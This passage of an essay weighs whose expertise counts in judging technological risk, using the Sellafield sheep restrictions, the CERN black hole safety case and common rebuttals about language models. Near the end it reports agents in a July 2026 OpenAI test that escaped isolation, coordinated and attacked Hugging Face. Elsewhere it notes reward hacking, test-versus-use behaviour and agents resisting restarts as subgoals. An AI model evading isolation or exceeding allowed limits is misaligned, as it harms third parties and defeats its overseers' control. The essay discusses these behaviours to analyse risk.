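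Contributory expertise is also narrow, including the farmers'. Many of them privately suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex on the coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists answered that the ratio between two forms of caesium identified the source, since it was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. The farmers were therefore partly right, but their suspicion had little to do with their knowledge of sheep. They had looked at maps of the contamination and remembered how secretive the authorities had been about the fire. Collins and Evans call this "discrimination", the ability to judge whom to believe without being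 able to judge the science.

Wynne's evidence comes largely from farmers who had lost money and were angry about it. Nisbet, a radiation specialist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, also faults the government for ignoring what the farmers knew, although she relies partly on Wynne for this. She adds that relations improved when farmers helped the monitoring teams take measurements and discussed the results with them.

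### Who decides which questions are technical

In 2003 Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy at Harvard, each published a reply to Collins and Evans. They objected that the theory takes the technical question as given, when the public should decide what the question is before anyone asks who is an expert on it. Wynne had already argued in his study of the farmers that the boundary between the scientific and the social is a convention that people can renegotiate.

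The end of the sheep restrictions, nine years after this exchange, shows why the objection matters. For most of the period, regulators asked whether a sheep contained more than 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over food safety, eventually asked how much radiation a person would receive from eating the meat. It estimated that even people with higher exposure than most would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year (a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose to the body), against a limit of 1 for members of the public from sources such as nuclear sites. The agency consulted the public and then lifted the restrictions. Scientists could measure the caesium and calculate the dose, but the agency could not use those results alone to decide which of the two it ought to regulate.

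Collins and Evans defended themselves with a distinction they had drawn in a 2002 paper between the political and technical phases of a decision. People take part in the political phase because they have a stake in the outcome, and a survey, a vote or a solicitor can represent them. They take part in the technical phase because they have a relevant skill, which nobody else can exercise for them. The public can therefore help frame the question in the political phase without everyone counting as an expert on the answer. Collins and Evans had already conceded in the 2002 paper that specialists may be working on questions that don't match the public's concerns, and may disagree with the public about what risk is acceptable.

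This reply seems right but incomplete. A vote can't establish whether sheep lose condition in pens. But the two phases are harder to separate in government than in theory, as Collins and Evans admit in the case of cars, where the same people are both expert users and voters. And if someone who builds AI says that its danger is a technical matter for engineers, he has already made the choice that Jasanoff and Wynne want the public to make. He may have good reasons for that choice, but they don't come from his knowledge of engineering.

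### Taking an AI risk claim apart

Collins and Evans's categories are useful once someone breaks a conclusion about catastrophic AI risk into parts, although they were not writing about that subject. Suppose a critic says there is a 1% chance that, within ten years, someone will use a language model to make and release a virus that kills a million people. As with loss of control, anyone checking that figure has to consider what the model can do, what it tends to do and how companies deploy it. They also have to consider whether the defences against an attack will hold. Whether a 1% chance is acceptable is a separate question.

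A training engineer, who runs the process that produces the model, has contributory expertise in much of the first part, and she sees test results that outsiders don't. But she can't tell from those results whether the model's advice would produce a working virus. A biologist who has grown viruses might see at once that a fluent set of instructions leaves out the step at which most people fail. An engineer who takes the instructions at face value is in much the same position as the two social scientists who found every answer about gravitational waves plausible.

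The risk also depends on how the model behaves. It might refuse to help, refuse at first but give in when the user rephrases the request, or behave better in a test than it does in use. Alignment researchers try to train systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when systems don't. An engineer who has spent her career making training faster may never have done this work and, as surveys of AI researchers suggest, may not know its basic ideas. Still, alignment researchers are worse placed than the sheep farmers, who had generations of experience with their animals, because they have to reason about future models from the behaviour of present ones.

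Economists, lawyers and political scientists usually know more about deployment than engineers, except on questions about an engineer's own company, such as whether it plans to publish its models' weights so that anybody can run them. Collins and Evans would count this knowledge as technical. They class global warming as a "reflexive historical" science. Such a science studies a single unrepeatable course of events that people's decisions help to shape, and they say it needs experts on politics and policy as well as on nature. Risk from AI fits the description at least as well. Ordinary citizens can sometimes contribute too. A nurse who has watched colleagues copy a chatbot's advice into patients' records without reading it knows something about deployment that the chatbot's designers may not.

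The critic needs a security specialist to assess the defences, because security work deals with opponents who adapt. A filter that stops nearly all harmful requests from ordinary users may do little against someone who keeps trying for a month, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter. The biologist's knowledge is relevant again here, because vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA are also defences.

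Anybody can work out that a 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. How much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits isn't a technical question, just as it wasn't with the dams. The answer sets the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking. The engineer and the nurse have an equal say in it as citizens. A philosopher can show that someone's stated values commit them to a threshold they didn't expect, or that an argument about what a model "wants" uses the word in two senses. This expertise bears on the reasoning in every part of the claim, but it doesn't qualify the philosopher to judge whether a filter works or give him a greater say than other citizens in how much risk to accept.

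None of these people can vouch for the whole figure. If each of the first four parts is a probability that assumes the earlier parts have come true, the chance of the catastrophe is their product. Suppose outsiders can put the chance of a sufficiently capable model only between 20% and 80%, and each of the other three chances only between 10% and 50%. The product is then between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10. An engineer who can narrow the first range to between 70% and 80% raises the bottom of the estimate to about 1 in 1,400 and leaves the top at 1 in 10. As in this invented example, someone can know one part extremely well and remain almost as uncertain about the total as everybody else.

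One important exception favours builders. If the engineer and the biologist could show that no model will be able to give the necessary help within ten years, the first factor would be close to zero and the others would hardly matter. The lack-of-standing reply would then have the separate premise about the risk that it needs.

### The critic who has read everything and built nothing

Suppose this critic has read every published paper on language models and argues about them fluently, but has never trained one. He lacks contributory expertise in training. He may also lack interactional expertise, since on Collins and Evans's account people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners and lose it when the conversation stops. In 2015 they warned against using a claim of interactional expertise to justify contributing to technical debates unless the speaker can show independent grounds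 for the claim.

There is a little evidence that reading is not enough. The astronomer who did best among the non-specialists in Collins's second test said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review and policy committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. His group still scored much closer to the social scientists than to the specialists.

Reading can also mislead people in ways they can't detect. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose claims to have found gravitational waves had been controversial since the early 1970s, published a paper connecting his findings with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field about the paper and found that nobody else had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility that they ignored it, although to an outsider it looked as if it might deserve a Nobel prize. A critic who had read everything published in the field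 might well have believed him.

The story also gives some reason for concern about the physicists, who dismissed a paper unread because of who had written it. Experience may have justified them in Weber's case, but people who treat warnings this way will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

Collins and Evans observe that people just outside a field are often more certain of its results than the specialists are, because the summaries they read leave out the doubts. Well-read outsiders should take this seriously, whether they are critics sure of catastrophe or columnists sure there is nothing to fear.

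People who have "built nothing" can have very different kinds of expertise, though. Collins and Evans note that computer companies consult their most experienced users as experts, and that hackers have the same kind of expertise, whether or not they are welcome. A critic who has spent thousands of hours trying to make language models misbehave has contributory expertise in how they behave, even if he couldn't train one. Another critic may talk with researchers every week and be able to pass a test like Collins's. Passing wouldn't prove that he understood enough for every purpose. Collins cites a 2006 report in which the physicist Alan Sokal said he was struck by Collins's grasp of the physics, but thought it wouldn't be enough for more ambitious sociological research on science. Similarly, a critic might follow every step of a dispute between AI researchers and be unable to settle it.

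The lack-of-standing reply is strongest when the well-read critic gives his own opinion of what the next model will be able to do. Listeners should generally trust the engineer more on that question, although she has a stake in the answer and experience improves predictions mainly where people regularly find out whether they were right. The reply is weaker when the critic reports other people's experiments on how models behave. He may know more than she does about deployment and defences. An engineer who has never spoken to a virologist would do badly in an imitation game set by virologists, and the claim about the virus depends on their knowledge as much as on hers.

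## When builders' expertise settles a question of risk

The people who work on a technology sometimes know enough to settle a question about its dangers. This is most likely when a tested theory covers the question, and when the experts have made many similar judgements and quickly learned which were wrong. Everyone else has good reason to accept the answer if the experts publish their reasoning and people who gain nothing from the result can check it.

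### Where expert judgement is reliable

Two groups of psychologists had reached different conclusions about whether experts judge well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the difference to which experts each group had studied. Decision-making researchers had mostly looked at professions that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive psychologists at fields whose subject matter stays the same, such as physics. The review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

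Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that the situation must contain reliable signs of what is going on and that the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Experienced intensive care nurses can tell that a newborn is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and they have seen many sick babies. Stock traders lack such signs because the price of a stock already reflects any useful public information. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

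An expert's confidence doesn't show whether these requirements are met. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. Kahneman and Klein also think that professionals are normally expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

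They were writing about intuition, and calculation is different. An engineer can work out the load on a new bridge without having watched similar bridges fall, because she relies on mechanics that others have tested on thousands of structures. Calculation matters for catastrophes because nobody gets to practise predicting them. A physicist who says a machine won't destroy the planet has to derive that from physics that has already been tested.

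### The black hole dispute at CERN

In 2008, the European physics laboratory CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, which fires two beams of protons at each other. Critics feared that the collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume it.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) recounts that physicists never took the danger of black holes made by colliders seriously, but their reasons changed. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a 1999 safety review for an American collider, called a machine that could make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The review assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space also had hidden dimensions, CERN's new collider might make a black hole every second.

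A safety panel set up by CERN replied in 2003 that these black holes would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest ones do so fastest. But nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, a physicist who had helped establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the collider had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

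The critics used his paper anyway. One of them was Walter Wagner, whom Physics World describes as a trained nuclear physicist. He and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, and the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the science.

Otto Rössler, who had trained in immunology and become a pioneer of chaos theory, made a more specific claim. He assumed that black holes don't evaporate and asked how fast one would grow. An atom is almost entirely empty space, so a black hole much smaller than an atom would drift through rock and only occasionally hit a particle it could swallow. Even so, Rössler calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. He expected scientists to be slow to listen, because the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field".

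Two journals rejected Rössler's work, and CERN's scientists neither cited him nor replied formally. But CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a gravity specialist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to examine the argument, and published his finding that it was invalid and inconsistent. Plaga's *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) raised the possibility that black holes that last a long time but not forever could be dangerous, and *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) replied the same month. Both responses dealt with what the critics had argued, so neither was a courtier's reply.

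### Cosmic rays and dense stars

CERN's best answer did not depend on whether black holes evaporate. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, began with cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the Earth from space. CERN designed the collider to give each proton 7 trillion electronvolts (a unit of energy), so that a pair collides with 14 trillion. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To produce an equally violent collision, it therefore needs an energy of about

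(14 × 10^12)² / (2 × 0.94 × 10^9) ≈ 10^17 electronvolts,

where 0.94 × 10^9 is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Physicists have observed cosmic rays with about a thousand times that energy.

A cosmic ray of at least 10^17 electronvolts strikes any given square centimetre of the Earth's surface about once in 600,000 years. The Earth has 5 × 10^18 square centimetres of surface, so about 250,000 of these rays arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have arrived in 4.5 billion years. Each of the collider's two largest detectors would see about 10^17 collisions over its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore repeated the equivalent of the whole experiment about 100,000 times on the Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times as much surface, without destroying either.

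Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a difference between the two kinds of collision. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. One made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the planet. In that case, the Earth's survival would not be evidence that slow black holes are harmless.

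Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this difference in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Steven Giddings had been among the first to predict that the collider might make black holes, and Michelangelo Mangano worked at CERN. They argued that most such black holes would start with an electric charge, and that the Earth or the Sun would stop charged ones however fast they were moving, so only neutral ones could get through. A black hole could become neutral by shedding its charge, but that process relies on much the same quantum physics as evaporation, so it is hard to see how a black hole could shed its charge and yet never evaporate.

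Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this could happen after all, and considered denser objects. A white dwarf is the collapsed remains of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and neutron stars are far denser. Both would stop even fast, neutral black holes. Cosmic rays strike them too, so if stable black holes were possible, some would have become trapped inside white dwarfs long ago and consumed them.

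How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance over which the hidden dimensions strengthen its gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so no distance would both endanger the Earth and allow the old white dwarfs to survive. With one hidden dimension of the largest permitted size, for instance, no white dwarf as heavy as the Sun could have lasted more than a few thousand years. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value least favourable to their conclusion, assuming that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and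 as slowly as possible in the stars.

This is a good example of expertise settling a question. Evaporation and hidden dimensions were untested, but the last part of the argument used well-tested physics and the observed ages of stars. The papers were public, so other physicists could check every step.

It is less clear that people with no stake checked the work. Johnson notes that nearly 9,000 physicists around the world took part in CERN's experiments, and says that everyone in the 2008 safety group came from CERN's own theory division. The group's report lists one of its five members at an institute in Moscow, but the other four did work at CERN. CERN's governing council also sought a second opinion from the CERN Scientific Policy Committee. CERN (2008) described the committee as 20 independent external scientists, though they were still advisers to CERN. The Nobel prizewinner Gerard 't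 Hooft served on the panel for the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The ages of the white dwarfs are more reassuring, since these astronomical measurements don't depend on anyone at CERN.

The physicists' word alone would have been a weaker reason for confidence. They had reached the same conclusion in 1999 and 2003 with arguments they later had to supplement, and CERN set up the 2008 group after journalists and the public kept asking about safety. The physicists' answer also applies only to a particular range of energies. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) carried out a new analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

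The collider has run at close to its design energy for more than ten years, and Rössler's deadline has passed. This counts against his calculation, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the white dwarfs are. In some of the cases Giddings and Mangano considered, a trapped black hole could take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that nobody should take such a figure as the chance of disaster, because it assumes that the argument behind it is sound, and people make mistakes in their arguments.

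Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the safety argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

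or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had said 1 in 10^40 instead, the answer would still be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues give evidence that serious flaws are at least that common. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

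The American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless. But even if most planets were destroyed, people would only find themselves on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The survival of distant white dwarfs largely avoids this problem, because people would still be here to notice if those stars had disappeared.

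Ord and colleagues calculated how safe CERN's collider would have to be if society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the collider's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument, and said the existing safety report should not be the final word.

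Their formula is correct, but this application of it is doubtful. They concede that nobody knows what chance of disaster to assume if the argument fails, and that their figures are only illustrative. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not usually mean that the thing is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the American safety case, for example, they found no sign of extra danger. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, whereas an earlier analysis had put one part of that risk, from a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below two in a billion.

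Ord and colleagues accept that several independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for combining them. If the argument from evaporation had one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the argument from dense stars had one chance in 100, both would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. Ord and colleagues also respond to the complaint that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a falling pencil could end the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it.

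The formula limits how small a risk anyone can honestly claim, but it gives no reason to think that black holes are dangerous, so it doesn't make Rössler's claim more credible. A physicist can therefore refute a proposed mechanism and still be unable to justify a figure like 1 in 10^40. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on the action threshold, which physics can't determine.

### Skill at building and skill at forecasting

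Knowing how to build a technology qualifies someone much less to predict what people will do with it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he conceded it might take ten.

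Software did become good at finding certain abnormalities in scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He knew a great deal about what neural networks could learn to detect in images, but his research had given him no particular insight into radiologists' other work, such as advising doctors and talking to patients, or into the regulation and liability that hospitals have to consider.

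One famous mistake, Hinton's forecast about radiology, doesn't show that builders generally forecast badly, and people remember this one because he was so confident. The mistake also counts against critics, since Hinton has become one of the best-known people to warn about AI. His record on radiology is as relevant to those warnings as it would be to reassurances from him.

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared specialists more broadly with "superforecasters", people who have predicted events on many subjects with unusual accuracy. In 2025 it checked the short-term predictions from a tournament it had held in 2022 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The specialists had given this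 an 8.6% chance by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Specialist knowledge may have helped a little on that question, but most specialists still expected it not to happen.

In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

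This agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts are right. The two groups may be relying on the same news and arguments, and most of the answers can't be scored for years. The experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a probability of 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A builder who knows how quickly models are improving could help to choose between those scenarios, but that knowledge wouldn't make the builder a good judge of the chance of catastrophe in either one.

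### Which questions about AI meet the conditions

In 2026, builders can settle some narrow questions about what their models do. If a company says its model can break into a particular test network, its engineers can find out within hours whether it succeeds, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. If the model succeeds, a critic who said it couldn't should concede the point. A failed attempt settles much less, because tests often miss what a model can do.

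Predictions about the next model only partly meet the conditions. Companies release models often enough for engineers to learn from their mistaken predictions, and they can measure how performance changes with more computing power. But the companies keep much of the evidence private, and they profit if customers and investors believe the forecast. The Olympiad result also suggests that people who follow the field closely can misjudge when an ability will arrive.

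It is harder to judge whether a safeguard will work after release. Engineers soon hear about published attacks, but they get no feedback when someone gets past a filter and keeps quiet, so they may learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case, an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he examined these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them.

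The question of whether people could lose control of much more capable systems meets hardly any of the conditions. Researchers only partly understand how present models produce their outputs, and they have no tested theory for predicting how later ones will behave. Nobody has had feedback on similar judgements, since no such system has existed. Many of the people who know the most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them. AI engineers also have no evidence from nature comparable to that of the physicists, who could point to stars that had undergone the equivalent of their experiment for a billion years.

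Expertise cannot support the "0% chance" that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave for the world ending in 2030. Ord and colleagues discuss this kind of assurance and explain that even if someone has an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, its probability is above zero unless the argument is certain to be sound. The risk may be extremely small, but Huang's experience of designing and selling chips could not show that it is zero.

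Critics who are certain of disaster also lack a tested theory of how systems much more capable than today's will behave, and there is no record of similar predictions by which to judge theirs. Governments and companies still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough expert estimates in such cases, on the grounds that doing nothing is also a choice and that officials who manage other risks often have nothing better to go on.

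## The claim that critics misunderstand language models

Nobody has a tested theory of how AI systems far more capable than today's will behave, but builders can still point out that a critic has a fact about current systems wrong. People who say critics lack the technical knowledge to judge AI usually cite such a fact. They say that language models only predict the next word, that they only manipulate fragments of text, that they have no goals, that they do what their designers built them to do, or that someone can always switch them off. Each of these claims has some truth in it.

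Most of the technical facts that critics are said to misunderstand describe how a company makes or runs a model. A conclusion about risk is a prediction about what models will do and what harm will follow, so drawing it from those facts takes a further premise. For example, an engineer may know that a chess program learned by playing millions of games against itself, but she can't work out from this which move it will make in an unfamiliar position. She has to study the finished program or watch it play.

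### Predicting the next word

Arlie Coles, a researcher in speech and language AI, calls language models "big autocomplete" in *Demystifying AI* (The American Mind, 2023). The software uses the text of a chat so far to produce a probable next word, adds that word and repeats the process. Coles thinks this leaves little room for a Frankenstein story.

As a description of how the output appears, this is accurate. But it hardly limits what the output can be. Write *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ for the words of a text. By the rules of probability,

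P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

A system that produces one word at a time can, in principle, produce any text. The quality of that text depends on how good the system's probabilities for each next word are, which the phrase "predicts the next word" does not specify.

Predicting well can also require abilities that nobody set out to create. Dean Ball, who thinks AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, gives an example in Hyperdimensional. Researchers trained a forerunner of ChatGPT to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The model was as good as any system of its time at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, because knowing whether a review is favourable helps to predict its wording.

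Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides evidence against some people's belief that a model that predicts the next word cannot look ahead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that researchers could trace parts of a model's internal computation and see how it plans ahead for rhymes when writing poetry. Amodei says that researchers had found only a small number of such processes, by hand, and planning a rhyme does not show that a model could plan a crime. But one example is enough to refute the general claim that a next-word predictor can't plan.

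The rebuttal also leaves out reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which developers reward whole answers, making the choices that led to a reward more likely. The model still produces its answer piece by piece, but the probabilities now favour whatever earned the reward over what a typical writer would have put next. Knowing this isn't enough to predict how the model will behave either, because a reward for passing a test favours a program that cheats the test as much as one that does the job.

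If next-word prediction made planning and long tasks impossible, it would also rule out most scenarios in which people lose control of AI, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself. It would do much less to rule out a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because the text itself is dangerous in that case.

### Fragments of text and their meaning

Brendan Dixon, a software architect, bases a different rebuttal on the input that models receive. In *Fearing the Terminator*, his October 2025 Mind Matters review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he explains that engineers cut text into tokens, typically three or four characters long. A model might receive "therapist" as "thera" and "pist", neither of which means anything. Training gives each token a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map with many dimensions, and moves related tokens closer together. Dixon argues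 that the model can place dogs near cats this way without knowing anything about either. He concludes that there can be no mind or reasoning without meaning.

Dixon is right about tokens, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. The individual letters in "therapist" mean nothing, yet people can read the word. Dixon could answer that people, unlike language models, know what therapists are from living in the world. That is a serious philosophical position, but it would apply just as well to a model trained on whole words. Dixon sees this gap in his argument and ends by asking whether a model trained on whole words could develop a mind.

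The interpretability findings suggest that "this is near that" is a poor summary of what happens inside language models, though they don't settle whether models understand anything. Amodei reports that researchers found internal patterns corresponding to abstract ideas, such as hedging, or musical genres that express discontent. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its pattern for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which led to Austin. In another experiment, strengthening a model's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

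Something can be dangerous without having a mind. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people. So if Dixon is right that models have no minds, that answers only fears such as that they will hate people or long for freedom. Dixon also grants that the correlations approximate meaning well enough to be useful. If models can use them to write software, they may also be able to write software that breaks into other people's computers.

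### Whether builders understand their own models

Dixon objects when Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies "grow" AI systems, because engineers set the numbers through a well-defined process, but he concedes that nobody can identify which numbers led to a particular output. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, uses the same word. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares a developer to a gardener who chooses the species and the trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Amodei writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that builders don't understand how their own systems work, and that "they are right to be concerned".

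Coles had written the opposite two years earlier: "We do know what we're building and how it works". Coles was responding to press coverage, including a New York Times podcast that said AI developers didn't know what they were building. Coles also argued that public misunderstandings of AI do harm, for instance by causing lawyers and their clients to lose cases.

Coles and Amodei disagree less about the facts than these quotations suggest. Understanding a model can mean knowing the procedure that trained it, knowing what it computes internally, or knowing how it will behave in new situations. A puzzle Coles uses to explain neural networks shows how these differ. The task is to find one number that turns 2 into 4 and 5 into 10 by multiplication. A neural network might start by guessing 1, which gives 2 and 5. Both are too low, so the algorithm raises the guess and tries again until the results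 are close enough. Anyone who follows these steps knows the training procedure. They can also see from the final number, 2, that the network doubles its input, and predict that a new input of 7 will give 14.

The training procedure for a system with billions of numbers is still fairly easy to describe, but nobody can see what the system computes by reading the numbers. Coles accepts this and argues that it is unsurprising, because developers decide in advance how many calculations the network will perform and so have no reason to expect each one to correspond to something in the world. This is a good answer to anyone who takes a network's obscurity as a sign that something is lurking inside it. But Coles regards the problem as a technical matter that journalists have exaggerated, while Amodei thinks it causes many of the risks, because developers who can't see how a model works can't predict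 harmful behaviour or easily rule it out.

Amodei explains that the inside of a model is hard to read because most of its units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Overlapping the ideas in this way lets the network store more of them than it has units. Researchers adapted a technique from signal processing to separate the ideas, and found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3%. He hoped that by 2027 such methods would reliably detect most problems with a model. Anthropic hopes to profit from this research, as he acknowledges, so it has some reason to present both the problem and its own progress as large.

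People can predict how something will behave without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they had seen its effects in many patients. Developers also learn about models by watching them, but they can only test the situations they think of. A model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it isn't deceitful, and Amodei compares testing for deceit this way to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

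None of this justifies a critic's certainty of disaster. Amodei says that the obscurity of models also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the dangers exist. In April 2025, he thought nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and he called the arguments for expecting them vague and theoretical. A lack of explanation also doesn't show that something is dangerous. People can't explain the exact shape of a snowflake, an example Amodei uses, and snowflakes are harmless. But a builder who knows only the training procedure can't use it to prove that a model will behave safely in a new situation.

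### Whether models have goals

Nobody types a goal into a model's weights, and a chatbot that has finished its answer does nothing more until someone writes to it again. Ball adds that people are prone to violence because of how they evolved, whereas AI has to satisfy customers who want it to be reliable. He also argues that a very intelligent system needn't want to dominate anyone. A reader replied under his post that this misses the argument, which is that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals and so escape human control, not that intelligence produces a wish for power.

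Geoffrey Hinton suggests that such goals might arise as subgoals, which are worth pursuing only because they help with something else. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton says the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that they may derive subgoals from it. A woman who has to catch a train looks for a taxi only because it will get her to the station. Similarly, an agent with a week-long calculation to finish might try to stop anyone from restarting the computer. Hinton thinks that subgoals could eventually include getting rid of people, which is a far bigger claim and needs its own evidence.

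If models pursued no goals, nobody would need to fear that they might resist control to achieve one. People could still misuse them, because a criminal who uses a model supplies the goal. Developers also supply a goal when they turn a model into an agent, which may then exceed the limits they set, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using a known flaw in a target program. Under the instructions, no other route would count. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

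These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another such organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR uses "believed" and "wanted" to summarise what the agents wrote and did, so its findings don't depend on whether the agents felt anything.

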